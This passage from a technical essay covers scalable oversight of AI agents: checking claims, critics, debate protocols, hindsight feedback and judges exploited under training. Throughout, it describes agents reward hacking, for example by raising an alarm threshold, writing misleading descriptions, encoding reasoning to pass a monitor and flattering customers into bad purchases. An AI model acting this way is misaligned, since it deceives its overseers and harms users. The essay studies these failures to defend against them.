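In the pipeline example, the agent proposes to write its test and explains why. The overseer, or a program working for her, splits the explanation into separate claims:

| Claim | How the overseer checks it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All the missing records come from one shop | Compare the shops' files with the database | True |
| That shop's till began writing dates in a new format last week | Open a file from before and one from after | True |
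| The same fault has come back twice after quick patches | Read the repair log | It came back once |
| The new test fails on the current code | Run the test | True |
| A repair that starts with this test has a 90% chance of lasting the month | Wait a month | Unknown |

She then makes her own forecast from the claims that passed her checks. Before reading the explanation, she might have put the patch at 0.55 and the test at 0.60. Now she knows that the cause is a single till and that a patch has failed before, so she lowers the patch to 0.50 and raises the test to 0.68, which is the approval for writing the test.

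The overseer doesn't use the agent's own figure of 90%, because it is a bare forecast that the overseer can't check today. If the agent earned approval by stating high probabilities, it would soon state 99% for everything. Bare forecasts become useful only if the agent has a record of accurate ones.

Short-term forecasts, such as a prediction that the test will fail again tonight, can build that record, as long as the overseer sets the reward before she sees the result.

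With two million steps to rate, nobody can check every claim carefully. Suppose a false claim raises the approval by g if the overseer doesn't check it. She checks each claim with probability c, and if she finds it false, she withholds the increase and subtracts a penalty f. False claims then lower the agent's expected reward only if

c × f > (1 − c) × g

Suppose a false claim gains the agent 0.10 if it isn't caught. To deter it, the penalty has to exceed 0.10 if the overseer checks half of all claims. If she checks one in twenty, the penalty has to exceed 1.9, almost twice the value of a successful repair. Penalties that large also punish honest mistakes and lead the agent to claim as little as possible. They make the whole response less likely, so an agent that picks a good action but defends it badly learns to avoid the action too. It is better to run automatic checks that take little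 effort on most claims, which keeps the necessary penalty small.

### When checking is easier than finding

The agent's explanations help only if checking a claim takes less skill or effort than finding it. This is often true for language models. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) gave models difficult programming problems and visual logic puzzles. The models solved 60% to 74% of them, but judged whether a proposed answer was correct with 76% to 91% accuracy. A model that accepted every answer would have been right about as often as the answers were correct, so the higher accuracy must come from spotting wrong answers.

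jessicat describes a pair of tasks that show when an explanation makes checking easy. Both use a one-way function, which turns an input into a scrambled output and which nobody can practically run backwards. In one task, the agent has to produce an output that comes from an input beginning with 111. The agent picks such an input and scrambles it. An overseer who sees only the output can't tell whether the agent did the task, however smart she is. If the agent also shows her the input, she scrambles it herself and compares.

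In the other task, the agent has to produce an output that does *not* come from any short input beginning with 111. It has nothing to show the overseer as evidence that the output qualifies. She could ask it to pick the output in a provably random way, but that method works for few other tasks.

In pipelines too, an agent can point to something it claims exists, such as a wrongly formatted date. But if it claims something is absent, for instance that its patch adds no made-up records or that its new threshold hides no faults, it can at best list the places it looked. An overseer worried about reward hacking most needs to check these claims of absence.

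Long arguments are also hard to check. If each of an argument's hundred steps has an independent 99% chance of being right, the whole argument has only a 37% chance of being free of errors. If exactly one step is wrong, an overseer who checks ten steps at random has a 10% chance of finding it.

Some knowledge never takes the form of an argument. Christiano mentions a system that learns to fly a drone. Training it on how well it flies seems much easier than training it to explain why a motor command suits a given situation. An agent that has made thousands of repairs may favour an action because it resembles others that worked. If asked for reasons, the agent can give some, but they may have little to do with why it chose the action.

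The agent can also have evidence that nobody else has, such as a server's reply that the agent didn't save. A company can mostly prevent this by recording everything the agent reads. Christiano suggests the same for the copied picture, so that the overseer can see any painting the agent looked at while it drew. But if the agent memorised the painting in its weights during earlier training, no record of the current task will contain it.

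### Paying for bad news

An agent that copied a picture could admit it, but admitting it lowers the overseer's approval. According to William Saunders, in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, Christiano raised the possibility of rewarding the agent for the overseer's rating plus a measure of how informative its explanation is. Saunders points out that this approach has a problem whenever a good explanation makes the action look worse.

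A small calculation shows how awkward the trade-off can be. Say the overseer rates a picture 0.90 if she believes it is original and 0.20 if she knows it is a copy, and she measures an explanation's informativeness by how far it moves her rating. An original picture earns 0.90 with or without an explanation. A copy earns 0.90 if the agent keeps quiet and

0.20 + 0.70w

if it confesses, where w is the weight on informativeness. With w below 1, the agent does better to keep quiet. With w above 1, copying a picture and confessing earns more than drawing an original one. So no weight gives the agent a reason both to draw original pictures and to admit to copying. Other measures of informativeness might avoid this, but they would have to reward the agent equally for disclosing that nothing is wrong, which is the kind of claim an overseer can hardly check.

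A second model that isn't rewarded for the action's rating doesn't have this conflict. In *Concrete approval-directed agents*, Christiano uses such a model to challenge proposals. The agent carries out 99% of its actions without review. For the remaining 1%, the challenger decides whether to object. If it objects, a person examines the proposal with the help of AI assistants and scores both the agent and the challenger. The agent gets +1 for a good proposal and −1 for a bad one. The challenger gets +1 for an appropriate challenge, −1 for an inappropriate one, and 0 if it doesn't object.

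With these scores, the challenger should object whenever it thinks the person is more than 50% likely to agree. That is too high a bar for rare disasters. If a step has a 10% chance of deleting the accountants' database, somebody should look at it. Reducing the cost of a failed challenge from 1 to 1/9 lowers the bar to 10%, since the challenger then breaks even when

0.1 × 1 = 0.9 × 1/9

A challenger also helps with claims that something is absent. The agent can't prove that its patch invents no records, but a challenger that finds an invented record can show it to the overseer, who can check it in seconds. If a capable challenger searches hard and finds nothing, the overseer has some reason to believe the agent, and how strong that reason is depends on the challenger's skill.

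### When a critic helps a weak judge

Elasky and colleagues tested how much one critic improves a judge's verdicts. A strong model answered a problem and argued for its answer, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. In a second condition, the strong model also acted as a critic, free to agree or disagree with the answer, and the judge read both the argument and the critique. The researchers knew the correct answers and scored the judges on how well they recognised right and wrong answers, giving equal weight to each.

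The critic helped in three of five pairs of models and made no difference in the other two. The table also gives the share of correct verdicts for which the judge had worked through the problem itself.

| Strong model and judge | Gain from the critic, in points | Judge did its own checking, without critic | With critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 7.3 to 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
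| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

In the three pairs that gained, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tried to verify what the critic wrote. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge largely stopped checking and summarised what each side had claimed. Because these two factors changed together, and there are only five pairs, the experiment can't show which matters more. The first pair's gain also depended on the judge's instructions, and the lower figure comes from a simpler prompt.

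Most of the improvement came from rejecting more wrong answers. In the three pairs that improved, judges accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right answers about as often as before. For training, this is more useful than accepting more right answers, because an overseer who accepts a bad action teaches the agent to repeat it, whereas rejecting a good action only withholds a reward.

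Elasky and colleagues also found that a single critique was enough. In the pairs that gained, further rounds of argument left the verdict unchanged 94% to 99% of the time. In a check on the programming problems, replacing the critic with a second advocate who gave and defended an independent answer did not close the gap, so the benefit didn't come from reading more text.

This suggests that the company could test a critic before using it, on past repairs whose results it trusts. It could compare how well the critic and the unaided judge identify the bad repairs, and read some transcripts to see whether the judge runs its own checks. The experiment used problems with definite answers. Elasky and colleagues hope that critics will also expose hidden assumptions in research proposals and long plans, but they didn't test this.

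### Training against the critic

A critic that improves verdicts on a fixed set of answers may stop helping once the agent learns what the judge accepts. Kirchner and others studied this general kind of training in 2024 with prover-verifier games, in which they repeatedly trained a model, the prover, to write solutions that a small verifier could evaluate. This made the solutions easier to follow, but Elasky and colleagues note that the method is designed to produce legible reasoning rather than true conclusions.

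The best current evidence on critics in training comes from *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a Google DeepMind paper by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026). They studied reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a language model's judgement is the reward. The agent, a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, solved competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed during training. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

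In the baseline, the judge read the agent's solution and voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. The agent's reward was the share of favourable votes. In the debate version, a critic read the solution and wrote an objection, which the judge saw before voting. If six of the eight votes favoured the solution, the agent received 0.75 and the critic 0.25. One model played both roles, so each training step improved it in both.

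The baseline agent soon learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy didn't fall after its peak. Peak accuracy was also slightly higher, at 74.7% compared with 72.6% for the baseline. An agent trained on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so the critic recovered about 45% of the accuracy lost to the judge's errors.

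The two-point gain is small, and the stable accuracy matters more, because a company without the right answers can't tell when to stop training. But the debate runs trained the solver more slowly, because they used a learning rate a quarter as large and used half of each batch to train the critic. Slower training may explain some of the delay in reward hacking, though how it would raise the peak is less obvious.

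The critic learned to exploit the judge too. In early runs, its objections grew longer until it won on almost every problem, because the judge was biased towards long texts. Kenton and colleagues had to limit objections to 150 words, which also kept the critic from fully explaining subtle errors. They think this kind of exploitation probably happens by default. Wells and others, who ran a similar experiment with different models at about the same time, also saw accuracy rise while the critic misled the judge with spurious objections.

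With a still weaker judge, hacking began sooner, but letting the solver answer the objection compensated for this. Elasky and colleagues found no benefit from such replies. Training probably explains the difference, because a critic rewarded for winning learns to make bad objections that sound good, which then need to be rebutted.

Each solution in this experiment is a single step, so the baseline's reward hacking is too, and one-step training would not have prevented it. A company could therefore use MONA against hacks that take several steps and a critic against misleading single steps.

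### Debate and the flaw nobody can find

Irving and others proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to judge questions they couldn't answer alone. Two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers and break the question into smaller ones, until they reach one that a person can settle.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a large change to a program. One AI writes the change and a second reviews it. The reviewer claims that a function returns a wrong value for a certain input. The first AI goes through the function line by line to show that it doesn't. The reviewer objects to a single line, which calls a library, and claims that the library behaves differently from what the first AI assumes. The first AI cites the documentation, and the reviewer replies that the company runs another version. The judge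 now only has to look up a version number and doesn't have to understand the whole change.

Irving and others proved that such debates can lead a limited judge to correct answers on very hard problems if both debaters have unlimited computing power. Real debaters don't, and a dishonest one can take advantage of that. Suppose it claims that a large number is prime. A fast test shows that the number isn't prime without revealing its factors, so both debaters know the claim is false. The dishonest debater splits the possible factors into ranges and claims that each range contains none. At least one of these claims is false, but neither debater can tell which, because that would require factoring the number. The honest debater has to challenge one of the claims and will usually pick a true one.

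An agent might claim that its repair to a data pipeline loses no records, and divide this into ten claims, one for each shop. The totals show that exactly one shop's records are incomplete, but neither debater can tell which shop it is. A critic who has to point to the faulty claim can only guess, and fails nine times out of ten. This is an obfuscated argument. Such arguments also appeared in experiments that weren't designed to produce them.

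Brown-Cohen and colleagues change the rules so that the critic no longer has to find the flaw. The agent becomes the prover, and its opponent becomes the estimator, who only states probabilities:

1. The prover makes a claim, and the estimator gives the probability p that it is true.
2. The prover splits the claim into subclaims. The estimator gives probabilities for these too, including how they depend on each other.
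3. The prover states whether p was too low, too high or about right. It earns w × d × (t − p), and the estimator loses the same amount. Here d is +1 for "too low", −1 for "too high" and 0 for "about right". To get t, a program draws the truth of each subclaim at random from the estimator's new probabilities, then sets t to 1 if the original claim follows and to 0 if it doesn't. The weight w grows from round to round.
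4. The prover picks a subclaim, and the two repeat the procedure with it. In the last round, a person's judgement takes the place of t.

The prover thus earns money, so to speak, by catching the estimator in an inconsistency. In the pipeline debate, the estimator gives the agent's original claim a probability of 0. It then states that exactly one of the ten shops is incomplete and each is equally likely to be the one, which gives every subclaim a probability of 0.90. These answers are consistent, so the prover earns nothing in that round. If it now picks a shop at random and calls 0.90 too low, and the judge can check that shop, its average gain is

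0.9 × (1 − 0.90) + 0.1 × (0 − 0.90) = 0

The estimator has defended itself without knowing where the flaw is. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, in general, an honest estimator can keep a dishonest prover's average gain low with effort comparable to the prover's.

An honest prover gets a guarantee only if it can answer all its own subclaims and its argument is stable. An argument is stable with factor ρ if the conclusion fails with probability at most ρ × ε whenever each subclaim fails with probability at most ε. For example, if two thirds of the studies on a drug find that it works, the claim that most studies do so has a ρ of 4. An argument that requires all ten shops to be complete has a ρ of 10.

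An honest prover is guaranteed an average payoff of 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of times the argument can be split. With d = 3, that is 1/256 for ρ = 4 and 1/10,000 for ρ = 10. Rewards that small would probably be hard to learn from. An agent with a correct but delicate argument may therefore lose, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept because the judge can't distinguish such arguments from false ones. Increasing the number of subclaims per round from five to ten also multiplies the bound on the estimator's effort by about 65,000.

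These proofs are about idealised players, and the July 2026 version corrected an error in how an earlier one defined stability. The proofs also assume that the debate ends in a question that a person can judge. But a debate about next month's data might end with whether the till's manufacturer will change the date format again. The overseer can't look up the answer, so she has to forecast it, though debate can make her forecast better informed.

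### Explanations that persuade without informing

An explanation that gives the overseer no new information can still raise the overseer's approval. Elasky and colleagues saw this in their comparison condition, where the judge heard only from the model that wrote the answer. On the logic puzzles, these explanations helped judges recognise correct answers but also led them to accept more wrong ones.

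People react in a similar way. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between a true and a false statement about a little-known scientific or technological development, such as mirror life, then read arguments by Claude Opus 4.5 and choose again. The researchers arranged for about half the participants to start with a mistaken general belief about the topic.

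After a debate between two copies of Claude, participants' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When participants could question a single copy that argued for one of the statements, possibly the false one, their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference that could easily be chance.

More than half of the improvement from debate could come from people merely losing confidence in a mistaken belief, since a participant who forgot her first opinion and flipped a coin would be right 50% of the time. An accuracy of 57.6% is also low for an overseer who sets rewards. Combining several people's judgments in a weighted vote did better, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

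AI judges benefited less reliably. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the drop could be due to chance. When several similar AI judges discussed a case, the only judge with the right answer gave it up more often than the only judge with the wrong answer corrected it. This happened even where the judges who were right had been more confident. The pattern reversed in groups of different models, which is another reason for a company to use different models as judges.

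None of these models had learned from the judges' decisions, but Kenton and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wen and others, which showed that training on human feedback can encourage convincing but factually wrong answers. For this reason, although Farquhar and colleagues suggest that a MONA agent could explain its actions, they expect that explanations can make single-step reward hacking more likely. The agent can learn to raise the overseer's approval by describing the same bad action better, instead of having to choose an action that looks better.

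One-step training doesn't weaken this incentive, because the explanation and the approval belong to the same step. The overseer can weaken it by keeping the explanation itself from the judge. In the pipeline example, a program would extract the claims, check them and pass on only the confirmed ones in plain, standard wording, so a confident tone or a flattering comparison wouldn't increase the approval.

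An agent could still mislead the overseer by reporting only some of the truth. If it wants to patch, it could correctly report that patching takes ten minutes and changes only one file, and that the last patch held for three weeks. If it leaves out that the till's new date format will also break the monthly report, every claim will pass the overseer's checks and the overseer will give the patch too much approval. The overseer needs a critic with access to the pipeline itself, since a critic that sees only the agent's claims can't notice what is missing.

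### Whether the agent's reasoning should affect its reward

Language models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text may contain what the explanation leaves out. If an agent writes that a higher alarm threshold will let later patches pass, the overseer can see the problem without a debate. jessicat considered letting the overseer see the agent's thought process, so that the overseer can use all the information the agent has. This requires the overseer to understand how the agent thinks. Written reasoning is easier to read than a model's weights, but it helps only if it reflects what actually determines the agent's choice.

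Using an agent's explanations to set its rewards can make them stop revealing its real reasons. In the Loan Application experiment, the ordinarily trained agent learned to write summaries that passed the monitor while nationality still influenced its decisions. Farquhar and colleagues treat these summaries as a model of an agent's written reasoning. They compare training against a weak monitor to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, because the training removes only the cases the monitor can detect. They conclude that developers who reward an agent partly through such a monitor shouldn't train it on the full return unless they can tolerate encoded reasoning.

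MONA avoided the problem in that experiment because the summary and the decision were separate steps. Many agents, however, write their reasoning and act in a single step that receives one reward. One-step training then still reinforces reasoning that hides its purpose from the overseer, if it leads to a highly rated action. To get MONA's protection, a company would have to treat the reasoning as its own step and reward it only with a separate approval. Agents would then no longer get the usual benefit of being rewarded for both together, which is learning to reason in ways that improve their actions.

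Kenton and colleagues had the solver and the critic reason in private and showed the judge only their finished texts. The reward did not depend directly on the private reasoning, except for a penalty for failing to separate it correctly from the finished text. This removes the direct pressure to disguise the reasoning. Some indirect pressure may remain because the same weights produce the reasoning and the finished text, so a model that learns to write misleading explanations may come to reason in the same style.

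The company can do the same and keep the reasoning for inspection. The overseer sets the approval from the action, the confirmed claims and the critic's objections. Other staff read the reasoning from a sample of steps, such as those with the highest approval, to check whether the agent has been misleading the overseer. If it has, they can fix the approval process, for example by adding an automatic check for changes to the alarm. They should avoid lowering the approval of the steps whose reasoning revealed the deception, because that would teach the agent to keep such thoughts out of the text. Discarding agents whose reasoning looks bad and retraining until one looks good also selects for disguise, though more weakly than rewarding each step for its reasoning would.

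## When the agent is rewarded for misleading the prediction

One-step training rewards an action for the future that the overseer expects, so anything that improves her expectations earns reward, whether or not it improves the future. Write Q for an action's true value and b for the amount by which she overrates it. Training favours the action with the highest

Q + b

and the agent can raise this sum by doing better work or by making its work look better.

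In the pipeline example, half of all faults are easy and half are hard. A patch holds for 80% of easy faults and 20% of hard ones. A repair that starts with a test holds for 90% of easy faults and 50% of hard ones. An overseer who can't tell whether a fault is easy or hard expects 0.50 from patching and 0.70 from writing the test. The agent describes each action it proposes, and the description is part of the action.

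| What the agent writes | Approval for the patch | Approval for the test |
|---|---|---|
| An accurate description | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| A false claim that the fault is easy | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| A false claim that the patch handles every date format | 0.80 | 0.70 |

Calling the fault easy raises both ratings, so the agent still learns to write the test but also learns to call every fault easy. The claim about date formats raises only the patch's rating, so the agent learns to patch, and its repairs hold 50% of the time instead of 70%. The error shows up in the month's result, which comes too late to affect the reward.

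This can happen without the agent planning it. Suppose the wording of a description typically shifts the overseer's estimate up or down by 0.10. The highest-rated of 100 descriptions of the same patch will then earn about 0.25 more than an average one. That is more than the 0.20 difference between a test and a patch, so training can teach the agent more about wording than about repairs.

### Advice that customers regret

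Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, argue that ordinary training from human feedback has this flaw. People usually rate a chatbot's advice before acting on it. This foresight feedback depends on the consequences they expect, and the advice itself shapes those expectations. The alternative is hindsight feedback, which people give after seeing the consequences.

In their model, a user talks to an AI system and then acts. Her utility is the sum of how well things go for her afterwards, with later events counting for less. The foresight value of the conversation is her expected utility according to her beliefs after the conversation. The hindsight value is her expected utility according to a separate predictive model, the world model. In both cases, her beliefs determine what she does. The AI can raise the foresight value merely by changing her beliefs, but it can raise the hindsight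 value only if she makes a better decision. The latter holds only if the world model isn't given the conversation.

Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution. Her utility is 1 if she buys the cheapest one that has it and −1 if she buys one that doesn't. A chatbot convinces her that a certain cheap model is 90% likely to have it. The foresight value is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.80. If that television doesn't have 8K resolution, the hindsight value is −1.

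Liang and colleagues also prove that feedback approaches the ideal as evaluators see more of the consequences. If they see N steps, the difference they perceive between two courses of events is wrong by at most

γ^(N+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

where γ is the factor by which each further step counts for less. With daily rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, the bound is 9 for N = 0, 0.38 for 30 days and 0.016 for 60 days. It covers only consequences that come too late for the evaluator to see, and it assumes that she judges the others by their real worth.

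Liang and colleagues simulated the consequences of a chatbot's advice, because waiting for real ones is slow and can harm people. They trained two small models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, to advise customers on products, restaurants or online courses. Each customer had one requirement and a choice of three options, and only the chatbot could see the options' features. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, simulated the outcome of each decision and chose the better of two conversations. Each task had 10,000 such comparisons for training.

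The simulated customer compared the conversations either before learning how the purchases turned out (immediate feedback) or after learning whether the item it had bought met the requirement (partial hindsight). The table gives results for Llama-2 in the shopping task. PPO is a reinforcement learning algorithm that keeps generating new answers during training, while DPO learns from stored comparisons. Ratings run from −1 to 1. Utility is 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying an unsuitable item. For a suitable item, it is the lowest price of any suitable item divided by the price paid.

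| Algorithm | Feedback | Customer's rating | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | Partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | Partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

Training on immediate feedback produced chatbots that pleased customers but left them worse off than if they had bought nothing. One chatbot recommended a $1,010 television for its 8K resolution, although the product data didn't specify the resolution. The gap between rating and utility was larger with PPO, perhaps because an agent that keeps producing new answers has more chances to find ones that the evaluator overrates.

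The simulation doesn't have to be very good. PPO still reached a utility of 0.12 when the chatbot's own model, Llama-2, replaced the larger model as the world model. Liang and colleagues explain that the world model's errors don't depend on the advice, so the chatbot gains nothing by trying to influence them.

They then tested two versions of Llama-3 on 200 people. Each person got a shopping requirement, consulted one of the chatbots, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then found out whether the item met the requirement, and everyone gave a second rating.

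| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret (would return the item) | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings are nearly the same, so a company that collected only those would see no reason to prefer the better chatbot. The participants didn't spend their own money or choose their own requirements, and both chatbots had learned from simulated customers. But the difference in utility is far too large to be due to chance.

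Under partial hindsight, the chatbot could also gain by hiding information that the evaluator would never see. One customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two of the three dishwashers had them, at $950 and $770, but the chatbot mentioned only the $950 one. The customer bought it and was satisfied, because partial hindsight reveals nothing about the items that a customer didn't buy. The harm was small, since the purchase has a utility of 770/950, or 0.81.

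### When hindsight helps

Farquhar and colleagues reply that Liang and colleagues address a single-step hack, telling people what they want to hear, and that hindsight feedback encourages multi-step hacks. In their Loan Application experiment, the multi-step hack returned when approval was based on rollouts. For future superhuman systems, they consider it safer to use foresight feedback and deal with single-step hacks by other means, such as giving the overseer AI assistance.

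Both can be right, because they study different kinds of action. A chatbot's advice changes what the customer believes about a television but not the television itself, so the world model can leave out the advice. When an agent repairs a pipeline, a simulator has to run the agent's code to predict how the pipeline will change, which lets the agent influence the simulated outcome.

Suppose the company has a perfect simulator, and the overseer can base her approval on her own forecast, on the simulated alarm, or on a simulated comparison with the shops' records. The agent can describe its patch as durable, start with a test, or raise the alarm's threshold and then patch. The higher threshold hides two thirds of failures, so the alarm stays quiet for the month with probability 0.50 + 0.50 × 2/3 = 0.83.

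| Action | Overseer's forecast | Simulated alarm | Simulated comparison with records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, described as durable | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Raise the threshold, then patch | 0.40 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| Start with a test | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The forecast favours the misleading description, the alarm favours the tampering and the comparison with records favours the test. Hindsight is therefore better when the overseer can easily recognise a good outcome and the agent can't alter the evidence of it. Most advice meets both conditions, and so do repairs if the simulation includes records that the agent can't alter. Foresight is better when the agent works for many steps on the systems that produce the evidence, or when nobody knows which evidence it could alter.

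Farquhar and colleagues' position also depends on a critic or a better judge being able to expose the misleading description. If neither can, an overseer who refuses to use hindsight will keep rewarding that description.

### Deceived in an imagined future

Even without a simulator, an overseer has to imagine how the work might continue, and Ngo argued that an agent could deceive her at this step. In his example, an agent writes a novel one paragraph at a time and has planned a bestseller full of pro-AI propaganda. To rate the first paragraph, the overseer predicts the rest of the book. The propaganda she predicts influences her a little, so she rates the paragraph slightly higher. Training then reinforces the planning that produced the paragraph, even though the paragraph's reward included no later rewards.

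The overseer could predict that the book will contain propaganda without working out what the propaganda would say. Ngo answered that she then couldn't tell whether the propaganda helps the book sell. He thought that predictions too coarse to recreate the manipulation would also be too coarse to train a competitive agent. To reward an agent for making the right bolts for a rocket, for instance, she has to know months ahead which bolts the rocket will need. He granted that manipulative plans might depend on finer details than useful ones do, but he expected the opposite, since engineering usually requires more precision than persuasion.

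This argument is weaker where the overseer can rely on the rules of thumb Shah described, for example that repairs which start with a test tend to last. It is strongest for unfamiliar plans that no rule covers, which are a large part of what a company would want from a very capable agent.

Alex Turner, another AI researcher, objected that a policy of seeking power would earn the most approval only if many nearly independent judgements all happened to favour it. Ngo replied that they aren't independent, because the overseer bases them all on the same expected outcome. If she wrongly believes a quiet month means a good repair, she will make the same mistake at every step that leads to a quiet month.

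Filan gave Lindner a version of Ngo's argument in which the agent needs no plan. An AI that makes chemicals happens to produce one that is slightly toxic and makes people feel good. The overseer imagines trying it, predicts that she will feel woozy and approve of it, and takes this as a reason to approve now. Training then pushes the AI towards chemicals that make her a little woozier. Lindner did not object to this story, and said that the reward for the outcome had leaked into the approval. But he thought an overseer would be more suspicious if she saw a prediction that she would take a drug and then approve of it than if she had already taken it.

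He suggests asking the overseer what she now thinks of the predicted events rather than how satisfied she will be at the end of the month, because a misleading final report could raise her satisfaction.

### Foreseeing the result but not the means

Filan concluded that the danger is greatest when the overseer knows a moderate amount. If she doesn't foresee the good result, she has no reason to approve of the step that prepares a hack. If she foresees both the result and the bad means of reaching it, she will disapprove. But if she foresees only the result, she will reward the step.

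Let h be the probability that she foresees the result and m the probability that she then also notices the means. She rewards the hack with probability

h × (1 − m)

A novice with h = 0.10 and m = 0 does so 10% of the time. An expert with h = 0.90 and m = 0.90 does so 9% of the time. An overseer with h = 0.90 and m = 0.20 does so 72% of the time.

Lindner accepted the reasoning but thought that overseers would usually be at one of the two extremes. Apart from prediction markets, he couldn't think of a plausible case where someone predicts the future well but misses that the path to it is bad. Judges trained on past results are another plausible case. Their training rewards them for predicting which repairs will do well, which they can learn without learning why, so it may raise h much faster than m.

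Filan offered another case, in which the agent hands the work to a second optimizer, such as a program, a company or another person. The overseer can check the optimizer's goal and correctly predict that it will succeed, but can't predict how. In the pipeline, the agent could propose to start a program that adjusts settings until the alarm has been silent for a week. The overseer may correctly predict that the program will silence the alarm without realizing that it could do so by changing the alarm's threshold.

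A rule against creating optimizers would be hard to apply. Filan pointed out that optimizers are difficult to recognise, since even asking a friend for help is a bit like creating one. Lindner saw this as the same leak as before. An overseer who approves of anything that optimizes a given target brings the reward for the outcome forward to the present step. Lindner said that designers have to avoid this when they construct approval, but that he had no general method for doing so.

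An overseer can still reduce the risk by rating the handover according to what the program can change. If the program can change only the repair code and not the alarm, its target matters less. Otherwise she has to examine the target as carefully as she would a reward function for ordinary training, because the program will exploit mistakes in the target the same way.

### Judges under training pressure

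In experiments by Kenton and colleagues, an agent learned to write wrong solutions that a language-model judge accepted. More recent work examines which of a judge's errors an agent finds and how quickly.

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) compares agents that learned to write code with and without a judge watching for reward hacks. The researchers searched the agents' answers for features associated with the judge's mistakes. One such feature occurred in 5% of the hacks from training without the judge and 29% of those from training with it. For another, the shares were 5% and 21%. So the hacks that got past the judge were more likely to have features that mislead it.

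More accurate monitors led to less reward hacking. Among idealised monitors, the more accurate ones also produced agents that were better at the task, but realistic monitors did worse than their accuracy would predict.

A likely reason is that a real judge's errors follow a pattern. Suppose a judge misses 10% of hacks, and a hack earns 1 if the judge misses it and 0 otherwise, while honest work earns 0.70. If the misses are random, every kind of hack earns 0.10 on average, so the agent earns more by working honestly. But if the judge always misses the same tenth of hacks, those earn 1 every time. The agent then learns to produce only those, and the judge's error rate on hacks rises from 10% towards 100%. The error rate a company measures before training is therefore a poor guide to the rate afterwards.

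An audit can still help if it takes into account how often the agent is likely to come across each error. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) estimates this before training starts:

rewarded errors per update = answers per update × share of answers of that kind × share that the judge wrongly accepts

In one set-up, the agent gave one kind of worthless answer about 4% of the time, and the judge accepted about 10% of these. That made roughly one rewarded error per update, which implies about 250 answers per update. Over 300 updates the agent would collect about 300 such rewards, about as many as an agent had needed to exploit a judge with a deliberate weakness. For another judge, the estimate stayed below 0.17 rewarded errors per update, which the researchers considered too low to be worth a training run.

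The same calculation shows why rare errors matter in long training. Suppose an agent writes a particular misleading description only once in 10,000 steps, and the judge accepts it 80% of the time. Over two million steps, training rewards it about 160 times, and more if those rewards make the description more common. But the company can include in this calculation only the kinds of error that somebody has thought to test for.

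### Better judges and more of them

A stronger overseer is the most direct defence, and the results on monitor accuracy support it. The overseer has to stay ahead of the agent as it improves, and she has to get better at recognising bad means as well as at predicting results. Filan's argument implies that an overseer who improves only at predicting results may reward more hacks than before. A company could test for this by showing the overseer past repairs that looked successful because of tampering, and checking whether she identifies the tampering or only predicts the success.

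Using several judges helps if they make different mistakes. Suppose each of three judges approves a misleading patch 20% of the time and a good test 90% of the time, and the agent is rewarded only when all three approve. If their errors are independent, all three approve the misleading patch 0.8% of the time. They approve the good test only 73% of the time, so the agent learns more slowly from good actions. If all three judges make the same mistakes, they still approve the patch 20% of the time, and training will make that kind of patch more common.

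Shared blind spots seem to be a serious problem in practice. In 2023, Jacob Eisenstein and others tested groups of reward models and found that the groups reduced reward hacking but didn't eliminate it, because all the models in a group made some of the same errors. Groups whose members were pretrained separately did better than groups whose members differed only in their final training. This suggests using judges from different developers, or giving each judge different evidence. For example, one could read the code, another could run it, and a third could see only claims that a program has confirmed.

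The company can also retrain a judge on its mistakes. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and Yu (2025) found that judges accepted some answers without any content up to 80% of the time, and they developed reward models that resist such answers and still perform well on ordinary ones. But retraining only removes the errors that staff notice, and the agent goes on learning from those they miss. Farquhar and colleagues call this approach patching and expect it to fail once agents find strategies that people can't recognise as bad. To decide what counts as a mistake, the company also needs results that the agent can't corrupt.

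### Rating an action that the agent doesn't take

Some actions interfere with the rating process. If the agent acts before the overseer rates the action, it could edit the script that computes her ratings. Jonathan Uesato and others proposed decoupled approval in 2020 to address this. The agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one, and the overseer rates the other. Training then makes the rated action more or less likely, while the executed action only moves the task forward.

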